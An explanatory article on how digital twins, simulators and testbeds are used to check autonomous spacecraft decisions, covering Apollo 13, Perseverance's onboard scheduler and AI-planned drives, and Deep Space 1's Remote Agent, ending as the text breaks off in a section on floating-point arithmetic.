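# Digital twins and onboard AI judgment: using ground simulation to validate an autonomous spacecraft's decisions

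## What is a spacecraft's digital twin, and which decisions is it asked to check?

A spacecraft's digital twin is a virtual model of one particular spacecraft. Engineers update it with data from the real vehicle and use it to predict how that vehicle will behave. Many spacecraft and planetary rovers now carry software that selects actions without waiting for commands from Earth, a capability called onboard autonomy. When this software picks a route across a slope or drops an observation to save power, people on the ground use a model to check its decision because they can't inspect the vehicle in person. How useful the model is for this depends a good deal on the type of model and the type of decision.

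### Why spacecraft decide for themselves

Distance is the main reason. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the delay grows with distance. The one-way delay is 1.3 seconds for the Moon, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017), which is why conversations between Houston and the Apollo crews had gaps of almost three seconds. For Mars, it varies from 3 to 22 minutes as the planets orbit the Sun, according to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, an engineer's account of how her team commands the Perseverance rover. It was nearly four hours when the Voyager 2 probe reached Neptune in 1989, according to *Voyager 2 Enters Final Planetary Encounter* (1989), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for planetary missions.

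A message and its reply take twice as long as a one-way signal. When Mars is at its farthest from Earth, a rover moving at four centimetres a second travels a little over 100 metres between taking a picture and receiving an engineer's order to stop for a hazard in it.

Contacts are also rare. To reach Perseverance, NASA engineers need reserved time on a Deep Space Network antenna, which must point at Mars just when the rover wakes and turns its own antenna towards Earth. The team ends each shift by writing a sheet of exact transmission times. Once the rover has its instructions for the day, it has to handle anything that comes up on its own until the next contact.

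The link to Earth is also narrow, so the ground works from a selection of the spacecraft's data. Voyager 2 recorded its Neptune images on tape and played them back to Earth later. Software can now do some of the sorting. *Automation of Mission Operations & Testing with Digital Twins* (Brown, Cutright and colleagues, 2025) mentions a JPL program that flags interesting sensor data for transmission. The measurements and event records that a spacecraft sends to Earth are called telemetry. Telemetry always covers less than the spacecraft's internal state, which is everything inside the onboard system that affects its next decision, including its memory, its estimates of its position and condition, its parameters and the timing of its processes.

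Telemetry can be wrong, too. During the Apollo 13 emergency of April 1970, an alarm indicated an overheated battery. In Spacelog's transcript of the radio traffic, Houston tells the crew that the coolant loop shows no matching temperature rise, so the battery's temperature sensor has probably failed.

### Simulator, testbed, twin

A simulator is software that computes how a spacecraft and its surroundings would behave, whether or not it is updated with data from a real vehicle. A testbed is a ground setup that runs the flight software, with or without real flight hardware. A rover testbed, for example, runs the rover's actual navigation program, usually with a simulator supplying the Martian terrain and sensor readings. A simulator alone might contain only a rough approximation of that program.

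Fidelity is how closely either one matches the real vehicle in the respects that matter for the test. A model that gets every temperature right may be useless for predicting whether a wheel will slip. Timing is easy to overlook. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a simulation as an ordered computation of changes of state, and notes that the simulation engine often determines the order without anyone having specified it. On the real machine, delays, update rates and available energy constrain what happens, so its behaviour can differ from the simulation's even where the equations are the same.

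The most careful definition of "digital twin" comes from *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, receives continuing updates from its physical twin, can predict beyond the data in hand, and informs decisions. The committee put most weight on information flowing both ways between the model and the physical system. Data from the spacecraft correct the model and help to estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly. A simulator that nobody updates is therefore not a digital twin, however detailed it is. The model's results then change what the spacecraft does, either automatically or through a person. A twin in this sense doesn't need any automatic authority over the spacecraft, because a flight controller can read the model's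 forecast and send a different command.

Agencies use the term much more loosely than this. In *End-to-End Example of a Digital Twin*, Hill (2024), who manages NASA's digital engineering programme, compared six official or industrial definitions for a course on solar system exploration. He found that all six include a virtual representation of something real and an exchange of data between the two. He treats the rest as a matter of degree, which he calls "twininess". It depends on the model's fidelity, how often it is updated and the nature of its connection to the vehicle.

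The term "digital twin" is sometimes applied to models with little or no apparent link to a spacecraft in flight. NASA's *JSTAR Digital Twins* describes a software-testing group's products, which emulate the flight computer, simulate the sensors and run the flight software exactly as its developers delivered it. These are apparently very useful testbeds, but the description includes no live link to a flying spacecraft. Brown and colleagues use the phrase "an entire digital twin" for a simulated spacecraft and ground system for a mission still in planning, when there is no physical spacecraft to send data. NASA also uses the term for two models of the James Webb Space Telescope: a thermal model, needed because the telescope would not fit in the agency's test chamber, and a three-dimensional display that let engineers follow the unfolding of the sunshield in real time. When a mission team reports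 that it validated a decision "with a digital twin", it is therefore worth checking whether the model ever received data from the spacecraft in flight.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what the mission needs. Both apply to the onboard software and to the model that engineers use to check it. For models, the National Academies define verification as determining whether the code correctly solves its equations, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. A program can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it correctly solves equations for the wrong kind of sand. A twin needs both checks repeatedly because it and the vehicle keep changing.

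### The Apollo simulators

Accounts of the digital twin usually begin with Apollo 13. After an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, engineers used ground simulators to work out what had happened and to test procedures for getting the crew home. NASA now presents this as the start of the digital twin, but the term appeared only around 2010, during NASA technology planning that John Vickers helped lead. Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of technology, writes that the agency "retrofitted an origin story". Michael Grieves, whose work on managing products through their life cycle fed into the concept, objects for a different reason. Oncea (2024), in *Digital Twins*, quotes him as saying that the Apollo simulators were not digital twins because they were physical counterparts of the spacecraft, with some digital parts.

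NASA had built the Apollo simulators to train astronauts. In *Apollo Experience Report*, Woodling, Faber and colleagues (1973) count three simulators of the command module, in which the crew travelled, and two of the lunar module, which was to land on the Moon. They explain that fidelity mattered so much because a space crew commits to the entire mission at lift-off, whereas a test pilot can explore an aircraft's limits gradually over many flights. The crews of the landing missions spent slightly more than half of their training time in simulators. In *Apollo Mission Simulation with Visual Presentation*, McCafferty and Lockwood describe a hardware connection that joined the simulators to Mission Control for rehearsals of a whole mission.

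During the emergency, these simulators served as a twin, with people linking them to the spacecraft. Engineers changed the simulators to match the damaged ship, tried a procedure, and sent the result back up. NASA's *Plan Train Fly* (2013) recounts that Mission Control had to transmit its extensive directions to the crew by voice.

One exchange in the Spacelog transcript shows how such a check worked and where it fell short. The crew needed to restart a slow spin that spread the Sun's heat evenly over the ship. Charlie Duke, an astronaut in Houston, read up a procedure and said it had worked pretty well in the simulator, with "no slosh or anything", meaning no liquid moving in the tanks. The procedure called for the commander, Jim Lovell, to bring the ship's rotation below 0.05 degrees per second, but Lovell pointed out that his instrument could show nothing finer than 0.1. Houston suggested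 watching a different set of needles until they stopped moving, then waiting another couple of minutes, and conceded, "Maybe it won't be quite like the simulator."

In the annotated transcript by Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues (2020), *Day 5, part 4*, the crew later report "a little bit of a wobble" in the spin and remark that gas venting from the command module is not helping. It is hard to say whether the missing slosh contributed. The simulator run had usefully shown that the sequence of steps made sense and that a person could carry it out, but it fell well short of forecasting the ship's motion.

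### What the software on board decides

The Apollo 13 crew could question procedures sent from the ground. On an uncrewed spacecraft, software takes the crew's place, and three quite different kinds of software make decisions.

Fault responses follow fixed rules. For example, if the battery falls below a set level, the spacecraft switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits to hear from Earth. Engineers wrote each rule, so they can list them all and trigger them one at a time. The JSTAR group does this with its software testbeds by injecting faults, such as data-bus errors and corrupted time signals, and watching how the flight software reacts. Combinations of faults are harder to test because there are so many.

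Planning and scheduling software chooses which activities to do and when, within limits on time, energy and other resources. NASA's Remote Agent, which ran on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, turned general goals into plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Perseverance has used an onboard planner since 2023 to reschedule its activities according to the time and energy actually available. A planner computes each schedule from the goals, the constraints and the vehicle's state at that moment, rather than following one written in advance, so a slightly lower battery charge can change the day's activities. To check the schedule on the ground, an engineer therefore needs to know the vehicle's state when the planner started.

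A learned controller is a function, typically a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands and gets its parameters from training. Some have recently flown in orbit. A learned controller has no list of rules for engineers to review, so they have to judge it largely by how it behaves in the situations they test. Brown and colleagues ask mission designers whether the learned software will work only on sensor data or also interact with the mechanisms that detect and correct faults. The answer matters because a mistaken fault response can lead to the loss of the spacecraft, while a misread picture may mean losing only an observation.

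### Before, during and after

Before engineers send commands, they can run them through the twin to look for problems. During a problem, they can use it to test responses and advise the spacecraft or its crew. Afterwards, they can use it to reconstruct what happened and why. Hill lists all three uses for a twin in operation, under the headings of performance forecasting, operational decision trades and root cause analysis.

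Light delay severely limits advice but hardly affects prediction, since engineers do that work before transmitting anything. If the one-way delay is *d* and the engineers need a time *a* to run the model and agree on an answer, their advice arrives no sooner than 2*d* + *a* after the trouble began, plus any wait for an antenna. With Mars at its farthest and half an hour of analysis, the minimum is 74 minutes. Apollo 13's crew had days, and their radio delay to Houston was only seconds. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, so no useful advice can arrive in time.

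NASA has tried a twin in something like the advisory role. For Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of the Orion capsule in 2022, a team spent ten months building a model of Orion's electrical power system, with over 9,000 components, and eight months validating it. Hill reports that the power system's engineers then used the model to look for the causes of a hypothetical fault and found it powerful and approachable. This is decent evidence that people could learn to navigate the model quickly, but little evidence that it would have predicted a real fault correctly.

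Reconstruction can take as long as it needs, provided that the right data come back. In March 2024, engineers were trying to diagnose a fault in a computer aboard Voyager 1, when signals took 22.5 hours to travel each way. They sent a command on March 1 and received the result on March 3. By March 10, they had determined that the signal contained a readout of the computer's memory, according to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*. Few missions get such a direct view of a distant machine's internal state, and the engineers needed an unusual command to get this one.

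### A safe drive and a right decision

JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains to a general audience that rover drivers can give orders in two ways. They can specify each movement, such as five metres forward and then a right turn of 90 degrees, or they can pick out a rock and tell the rover to find its own way there safely.

Suppose they choose the second. The rock is 100 metres away, the rover moves at four centimetres a second, and it has two hours before it must stop and turn its antenna to Earth. Measuring the rock takes one hour, and the direct route takes a little over 40 minutes, so there is time for both. But the navigation software misclassifies a dark shadow as a boulder and picks a 250-metre route around it. That drive takes more than 100 minutes, which leaves too little time for the measurement.

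Engineers then run the detour through a digital twin. In the simulation, the wheels grip, the tilt stays within limits and the battery has charge left at the end of the drive. This supports the correct claim that the command will execute safely. The decision was still wrong, because the direct route was clear and the rover gave up its measurement unnecessarily.

Running the same navigation software on a testbed with the same images would not expose the mistake, because the ground copy would find the same boulder and choose the same detour. Their agreement would show that the copy reproduces the original software's behavior, including its errors. To catch the error, somebody has to supply information that the software lacked, perhaps a picture from orbit or a geologist's opinion of the shadow, and judge how much the measurement was worth compared with a wider safety margin.

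A drive can also turn out to be unsafe even though a careful human driver with the same images would have chosen the same route. Suppose the direct route looks firm in every image, but a thin crust gives way over soft sand when the rover takes it. Anyone checking whether the rover made the right choice must first decide whether to judge it by what it could have known at the time or by what was under the crust.

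## How are digital twins used to check autonomous decisions on Mars today?

The Perseverance team has to check two kinds of decisions, the rover's drive routes and its daily schedule. Engineers plan the routes on Earth, so they can simulate each one before sending it and change it if the result worries them. Since October 2023, software on the rover has revised the schedule about 16 times a day on average, and nobody on Earth sees a revision until later. Engineers can test that software beforehand and estimate what it is likely to do, but they can't approve each choice.

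### A route from Earth

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 metres and then 246 metres along routes planned by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the drives as the first of their kind on another world. Claude ran on Earth, so these were not onboard decisions. It placed the waypoints for each route, a job human rover drivers usually do. Waypoints are normally no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover takes up a new set of instructions at each one.

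JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving the rover. Claude then examined high-resolution orbital images and slope data, and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

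Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through what JPL calls its digital twin of the rover. JPL writes that the engineers wanted to make sure the instructions were "fully compatible with the rover's flight software", and that they verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic describes the check differently, writing that the simulation modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along its route.

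JPL's version describes verification. A set of commands would fail such a check if, for example, the flight software rejected one of them. Anthropic's version also covers validation, because where the rover ends up depends on the ground as well as the software. A simulation that runs the flight software over a model of the terrain could do both, because it produces much the same kinds of telemetry as a real drive, and engineers can search that telemetry for rejected commands and dangerous tilts. However, the accuracy of its hazard predictions is limited by the accuracy of the terrain model.

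The figure of 500,000 is a count of quantities, all of which could come from one run over one version of the terrain, so it is less informative than it looks. Neither account mentions how many versions the engineers tried or what result would have made them reject the route. Soft sand would affect many variables at once, from wheel slip to battery charge, but the simulation would show those effects only if the model included soft sand.

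People looking at images found the only weakness that either account describes. Claude had worked from overhead images. The rover drivers also had ground-level images, which showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but because of them, JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" can be true only of the draft.

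Once Claude's waypoints were in place, the rover's navigation system, AutoNav, took over to steer around obstacles between them, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. JPL's animation of the December 10 drive shows the options AutoNav weighed as black lines extending ahead of the rover. A simulation run before the drive could only show what AutoNav would do on the modeled terrain. It couldn't check AutoNav's choices against the real obstacles, because those choices depended on pictures the rover had not yet taken.

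Both drives went well, and the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. But the two drives are thin evidence of safety. They total 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). A single bad drive can also strand a rover, as happened to the earlier rover Spirit, which entered a sand trap in 2009 and never left it.

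### The cost of a fixed timetable

Perseverance's onboard planner was developed because predictions made on the ground were too cautious. For more than two and a half years after landing, the rover followed timetables written on Earth. In an example from *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the computer wakes at 11:42:03, remote observations start at 11:54:30, a drive starts at 13:12:34, and the computer shuts down at 15:59:12. If the observations finish early, the rover still waits until 13:12:34 to start the drive.

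Activities on Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor, took on average 28% less time than the ground models had predicted, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020). An activity scheduled for an hour typically needed about 43 minutes. The modellers overestimated deliberately because, when start times can't move, an activity that runs long collides with the next one or drains the battery, while finishing early only wastes time. As a result, the rover spent much of its day idle.

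Perseverance also uses energy while idle. Its power source produces electricity constantly, but the computer uses more than that whenever it is awake, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. JPL (2024) presented onboard scheduling as part of how Perseverance would meet a requirement to accomplish more per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes) than Curiosity had.

### How the planner fills a day

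Operators now send a list of activities and the conditions on each, and leave most of the timing to the rover. In Connell and colleagues' example, the remote observations should take 53 minutes, may run at any time between 11:30 and 13:30, and need a warm camera and mast. The drive must start after the observations and needs warm wheel motors. Pictures of the new location must come after the drive.

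One part of the planner builds a schedule from this list. It takes the activities in order of priority, and for each one it works out which times would satisfy each condition taken alone. If *V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₖ are the sets of times that satisfy an activity's *k* conditions, the candidates are the times in all of them:

*V* = *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂ ∩ … ∩ *V*ₖ

If *V* is empty, the scheduler leaves the activity out of the plan. Otherwise, it looks within *V* for a time when the necessary heating and waking also fit, the battery stays above its minimum charge, and the total power draw stays below its maximum. It schedules the activity for that time and moves on to the next.

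Computer scientists call this kind of algorithm greedy because it takes an acceptable option at each step and never revisits the choice. Suppose two half-hour activities both need the robotic arm. The first can start any time from noon to 2 p.m., preferably at noon, while the second must start at noon. If the first has the higher priority, the scheduler puts it at noon and has no room for the second, although delaying the first by half an hour would have accommodated both. The priorities that people set on Earth therefore strongly influence what the rover does.

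The designers accepted this weakness because the rover's computer is slow. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the scheduler, which gets only a share of the processor, runs several thousand times slower than it would on a typical laptop. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a target of less than 30 seconds per run and a conservative estimate of 60 seconds. A simple algorithm is also easier to reason about. The team derived a formula for the scheduler's running time and proved that it always finishes, which simulated runs alone could not have done, by showing that every part of it does a bounded amount of work.

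A second part of the planner, the plan controller, adjusts the schedule once a second as events unfold. If the observations end early and the wheel motors are warm, it can start the drive early. If the motors are colder than expected, it can heat them for longer and delay the drive. If the delay grows too long, it vetoes the activity and leaves the scheduler to find another time for it (Parjan and Gaines, *In OBP We Trust*).

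The scheduler also reruns whenever the rover wakes up, an activity fails, or one ends much earlier or later than planned. A timer triggers it about once an hour as well. Because each run takes time, the planner keeps a short "commit window" in which the scheduler can't start anything new. Otherwise, the first activity in a new schedule could already be late when the run finishes. A difference of a few degrees in a motor's temperature can therefore change how long the heating takes, which shifts the drive and may trigger a new schedule for the afternoon.

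### Testing the planner on the ground

Because engineers can't test every way an afternoon on Mars could go, the team relied mainly on tests of one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up. They ran these tests on four set-ups, each containing more of the real rover than the one before.

| Set-up | What was real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim, a lightweight simulator | The planner's code | Drafting and refining tests |
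| Workstation Testset, a software-only testbed | All the flight software | Most of the official tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computers | Tests of performance and of detailed heating behaviour |
| Vehicle System Testbed, a near-copy of the rover | Flight software, computers, battery, heaters, mechanisms and instruments | Tests of whole activities, such as driving |

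The software-only testbed's main advantage was speed. Parjan and Gaines report that it ran at six times real time, so a sol took a little over four hours, and that many people could run tests at once. Reich and Chien later reported eight times real time. Because the testbed's processor was simulated, the team moved to real flight computers for questions about performance. The full rover had real heaters and a real battery, but it ran in Earth's gravity and air.

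For each test, the engineers worked out what the planner should do, created the conditions and compared the result with what they expected. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer sent a command that made A fail. C dropped out of the schedule, and two later activities, which required only that C had finished or was not going to run, went ahead. The rover's driving team planned to arrange its activities this way, so the test checked that one failure wouldn't stop the rest of the day's activities.

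Another test checked that the software treats any condition about a nonexistent activity as false, as its specification requires. Suppose B may run if A succeeds or if X is not on the schedule, and there is no activity X. An operator might expect B to be allowed to run because X isn't on the schedule, but under this rule B may run only if A succeeds. Passing the test shows that the software follows the specification here, but not that the rule is a good one.

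For the planner's first release, Parjan and Gaines count 32 verification activities, or groups of tests, covering 154 requirements. The team found 57 anomalies and resolved them all. They resolved some with a workaround, such as a new rule for operators, instead of a software fix. Reich and Chien's figures from February 2025 differ slightly: 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, with 139 requirements and guidance items passed. The number of requirements is probably lower because they were counted differently.

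Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. The planner has to predict how long a motor will take to warm up, and control of the heaters passes from the main computer to a separate unit when the rover sleeps. If heating stops partway, it is unclear how much heat has reached the inside of the mechanism. Engineers tested such cases by feeding false temperatures into the simulated sensors. This method works well for testing how the planner reacts to a given temperature, but it doesn't show whether the real motor would have reached that temperature.

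Perseverance had already worked on Mars for about 500 sols, so the engineers could take real plans from sols 100 to 600, convert them to the new format, and see what the planner would have done with them. A new mission would have no such plans. The engineers had also intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, which use many randomly varied simulations, but dropped them once they had flight data. Reich and Chien remark that such testing "would have been critical at landing". Dropping the tests seems reasonable, although old plans can only represent conditions similar to those the rover had already met.

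### From one timeline to many

Monte Carlo simulation is also used to prepare each plan. Because the planner's timeline depends on how long each activity takes, operators can't look at a single timeline to know when everything should happen, as they could with a fixed timetable. *Optimizing Parameters for Uncertain Execution and Rescheduling Robustness* (Chi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a ground program that generates different possible days by simulating the same plan many times, letting activities finish early or late at random and rerunning the scheduler as the rover would.

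The program can use these runs to estimate how likely each activity is to happen. If an activity takes place in 95 of 100 simulated days, the estimate is 95%, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2 percentage points. Chi and colleagues also look at the schedules the rover would have made during each run. If an activity ran in the end but was missing from some of the earlier schedules, it came close to not running, and may not run on Mars.

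The program then raises the priority of each activity that failed to run in the simulation, ideally only above the activities that compete with it for the same equipment at the same time. It can also shift the preferred times of other activities to make room. Then it simulates everything again. The first goal is to get every activity done, and the second is to leave as much charge as possible in the battery for the next plan. In Chi and colleagues' trials, this search did better than several fixed ways of setting priorities, including a human expert's.

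The computing bill explains why this happens on Earth. One round of simulations takes roughly

*C* = *M* × *R* × *s* × *c*

where *M* is the number of simulated days, *R* the number of times the scheduler runs in each, *s* the time for one run and *c* a constant cost of simulating the execution. With 100 simulated days and 15 scheduler runs in each, there are 1,500 runs. At 60 seconds apiece, the rover's computer would need 25 hours, longer than a sol. Even on the ground a round can take minutes, which limits how many rounds operators can fit into a planning shift.

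The standard error covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, but the probabilities also depend on how well the program models the length of each activity. Chi and colleagues vary only these durations, and energy and data use change with them because the model treats both as rates. If a battery holds less charge than the model assumes, all 100 simulated days will contain the same mistake, and their results may still agree closely.

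Operators can also see what the planner might do by using Copilot, a scheduler on the ground with the same core algorithm as the one on the rover. When Copilot can't place an activity, a companion tool called Crosscheck identifies the cause. It reruns the scheduler with only part of the priority list, halving the range each time, until it finds the step at which the activity could no longer be scheduled. It then tests the conditions one at a time, in pairs and in larger groups to find those that conflict. An operator can relax one of them before sending the plan, instead of learning the next day that the rover left out an activity.

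A program called SSim is the closest thing to a digital twin of the planner. It contains real modules of the flight software, takes its starting state from the rover's telemetry, and simulates both plan execution and rescheduling. Connell and colleagues list several ways it still differs from the rover. SSim uses predicted battery charge and temperatures, and because its activities have different durations from the real ones, it reschedules at different moments. *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy* (2026), a survey of simulators for planetary robots, finds only limited treatment of power and computing limits, with gaps in how simulators account for a mission's overall resources.

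Connell and colleagues acknowledge that the rover's schedule "can vary greatly from the ground schedule". After each downlink, a tool rewrites the ground team's plan to match what the rover actually did, and SSim can start its next forecast from there. Another tool reruns the planner's code from starting conditions the rover recorded, so engineers can trace a particular decision.

When the planner was new, the team also gave it less freedom so that its behavior would be easier to predict. Automatic constraints kept activities in order, limited how far each could move in the schedule, and reduced how many could run at once. These constraints were partly meant to build trust, and they also made testing easier by leaving fewer possible daily schedules to check.

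### The planner's record on Mars

After trials on the Earth-bound rover in 2022, the team let the planner control Perseverance for three short periods between May and July 2023, then held a final rehearsal on Earth in August. *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes how adoption continued in steps after the planner took over on October 5. The first release could save energy only for later sols, and some of that energy was wasted because the battery was already at its limit. The second let the rover use the saved energy on the same sol for optional activities that operators had marked in advance. According to JPL, all the capabilities the team wanted were available by May 2024.

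By September 25, 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, including 17.4 kilometres of driving (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). It had run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol, close to the 15 that Chi and colleagues had assumed in 2019. Reich and Chien found that the number of runs ranged from 5 to 55 per sol. By December 2025, the planner had passed 700 sols of operation and 20 kilometres of driving (Chien 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

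The team has gone back to fixed timetables only for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact, and never because of a fault. Reich and Chien count six anomalies in flight by early 2025, compared with 59 problem reports from testing. Ground tests therefore found about nine-tenths of the problems known by then, which is a good result. That fraction can't include problems that had not yet caused visible trouble, and a schedule that is safe but wasteful might never show up as an anomaly.

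Soon after the planner took over, one drive went 70 metres farther than predicted and freed a whole sol for other work. The planner has also improved some of the rover's measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds, works best within a certain temperature range, and the old timetables often overheated it as a precaution. The planner can start heating later on a warm day and begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready.

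*The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. In a 2025 talk, Chien presented an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that operators had requested directly. Chien thinks the planner helps more by saving sols that the rover would otherwise spend recharging, which shortens the whole chain of work leading to a rock sample.

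The highest published estimate is an increase of more than 10% in science productivity, which Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) attributes to a paper on the planner. This is compatible with the 7.7%, which leaves out the recharging sols. Any figure for the overall gain depends on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done on a fixed timetable, without the planner.

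## Can a ground simulator reproduce the internal state of the onboard system?

A ground simulator can reproduce the onboard system's internal state exactly, but only if engineers have everything that went into producing that state. They sometimes have this for a small program with well-recorded inputs. Usually the link to Earth is too slow to send all of this data, so they reconstruct part of the state and infer the rest from the spacecraft's behaviour.

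### What an exact replay needs

An onboard system can be described as a program that updates its state in steps:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *θ*, *τ*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

Here *f* is the software and *x*(*t*) is the content of its memory at step *t*, including its estimates of the spacecraft's condition. The inputs *u*(*t*) are the sensor readings, messages and commands that reach it. The parameters *θ* come from its data files. The timing *τ*(*t*) is the order in which its processes run and its messages arrive, and *w*(*t*) is noise, such as a random number the software uses to break a tie. Parameters and timing are also part of the internal state, but they appear separately because engineers get them in different ways.

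If the ground copy matches the original in all of these, it will match at every later step, but a difference in any one of them can persist because each state feeds into the next.

| Needed for an exact replay | What the ground usually has | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same code | Its own copy of the flight software | The same processor or the same build of the program |
| The starting state | Selected values from telemetry | Most of the memory |
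| The inputs | Sensor readings at intervals | Images, and readings between the samples |
| The parameter files | Copies of the files it sent | Later changes on the spacecraft |
| The order of events | Time-stamped records of major events | The order of small steps inside the software |

Telemetry therefore supplies part of the starting state, part of the inputs and a rough order of events. The code and the parameter files normally come from the ground team's archives.

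*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of telemetry on JPL missions. Channels are measurements over time, such as battery voltage. Event records are short messages about single events, such as the start of a task. Data products are larger files, which may include snapshots of parts of the memory. Engineers chose these to monitor a spacecraft's health, and enough data for that can be far too little for a replay. JPL also describes a difficulty specific to autonomy, that the software may change the spacecraft's state in response to information the ground doesn't yet have.

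### The Remote Agent's asteroid file

The Remote Agent team had an unusually good ground copy of the planner that flew on Deep Space 1, which *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) calls a "ground twin". The twin ran the same program as the onboard planner and received live telemetry. A testbed called Papabed supplied the other flight software that the planner consulted, including the navigation program and the code that predicted how long the spacecraft's turns would take. The team built the twin partly to reassure the spacecraft's operators, who were less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of the Remote Agent.

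On May 16, 1999, the day before the experiment, the team ran the planner on Papabed under what they believed were flight conditions. The planner searches for a plan by adding tasks and constraints to an incomplete one. When it reaches a dead end, it backtracks, undoing recent choices and trying others. A display on the ground plotted search depth against the number of steps taken, so a search with no dead ends would give a straight diagonal line. In flight the next day, the line bent away from the diagonal because the planner was backtracking significantly more than it had on the ground.

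The planner still produced a correct plan. The engineers later traced the difference to the file of asteroid goals, which listed targets for the spacecraft's navigation pictures. The spacecraft's copy of the file differed from the one on Papabed. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the planner was solving "a slightly different problem" from the one it had solved on the ground.

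The team took this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. That seems fair, but the episode is less encouraging about ground copies. The software's developers thought conditions on the ground were practically identical to those in flight, and they were wrong. They noticed quickly because the telemetry included the planner's progress as well as its finished plan.

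A second discrepancy arose later that week, during a shorter run. A message about the state of the ion engine disappeared between the flight software and the Remote Agent, and Bernard and colleagues never found out why. The Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state then diverged from the true state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run achieved its remaining objectives.

If engineers had given a ground copy the engine's true readings throughout, it would have estimated the engine's state correctly and failed to reproduce the Remote Agent's incorrect estimate. An exact replay needs the inputs the software actually received, including any errors and gaps.

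Messages can also disappear on the way to Earth. The Remote Agent's telemetry was incremental, so engineers often needed earlier messages to interpret a later one. One display couldn't handle missing packets and sometimes showed the plan's progress incorrectly. Bernard and colleagues note that periodically resending the monitor values would have prevented the problem with the engine estimate, and the same approach would help a ground display recover.

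### Eighteen hours for one snapshot

Sending the software's entire memory to Earth would settle what its state was. The Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory, and Nayak and colleagues give the downlink rate during the experiment as about 4 kilobits per second. The transfer would have taken

32,000,000 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 4,000 bits per second = 64,000 seconds

or about 18 hours. That assumes an uninterrupted link with nothing else to send, whereas Deep Space 1 couldn't communicate while it was turned to photograph asteroids. Sending all 128 megabytes of the spacecraft's memory would have taken 71 hours, longer than the two-day experiment.

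The software would also have kept changing its memory during the transfer, so the spacecraft would have had to save a copy first. The Remote Agent had only 16 megabytes of file space, too little for an uncompressed copy. The team had compressed the program by a factor of about three before sending it up. If the memory had compressed equally well, the copy would have fitted and taken about six hours to send, but it would have shown the state at only one moment.

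Recording the inputs can require much less data. Each time the Remote Agent started, the spacecraft unpacked the same program file into its memory, so engineers knew a good deal about its starting state. With a complete log of the inputs and their order, they could in principle recompute everything that followed. If such a log took 50 bytes a second, it would use a tenth of the link's capacity. The Perseverance team does something similar when it reruns the rover's planner from recorded starting conditions.

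But a single one-megabyte image would take 33 minutes to send at the same rate. Castano and colleagues expect that distant missions often won't be able to send the images an onboard detector analysed, or the full spacecraft state a planner used each time it ran.

Ground software can compute some of the missing state. Bernard and colleagues ran a copy of the Remote Agent's diagnosis program on Earth. The telemetry contained only the independent variables in the program's model of the spacecraft, and the copy computed the rest. For example, if a camera has no power whenever its switch is open, telemetry that gives the switch's position doesn't also have to report the power. This works as long as the model is right and the reported switch position matches the one the onboard program used.

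Engineers can also check whether two copies agree without sending either one, by comparing their checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from the contents of a file or a block of memory. If the spacecraft and Papabed had each computed one for the asteroid file, engineers could have learned from a few bytes of telemetry that the files differed, but not which asteroids were different.

### When the same input gives a different output

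An exact replay also requires the two computers to do the same arithmetic. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and they round the result of each operation. The order of the operations can therefore change the answer, as in this example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
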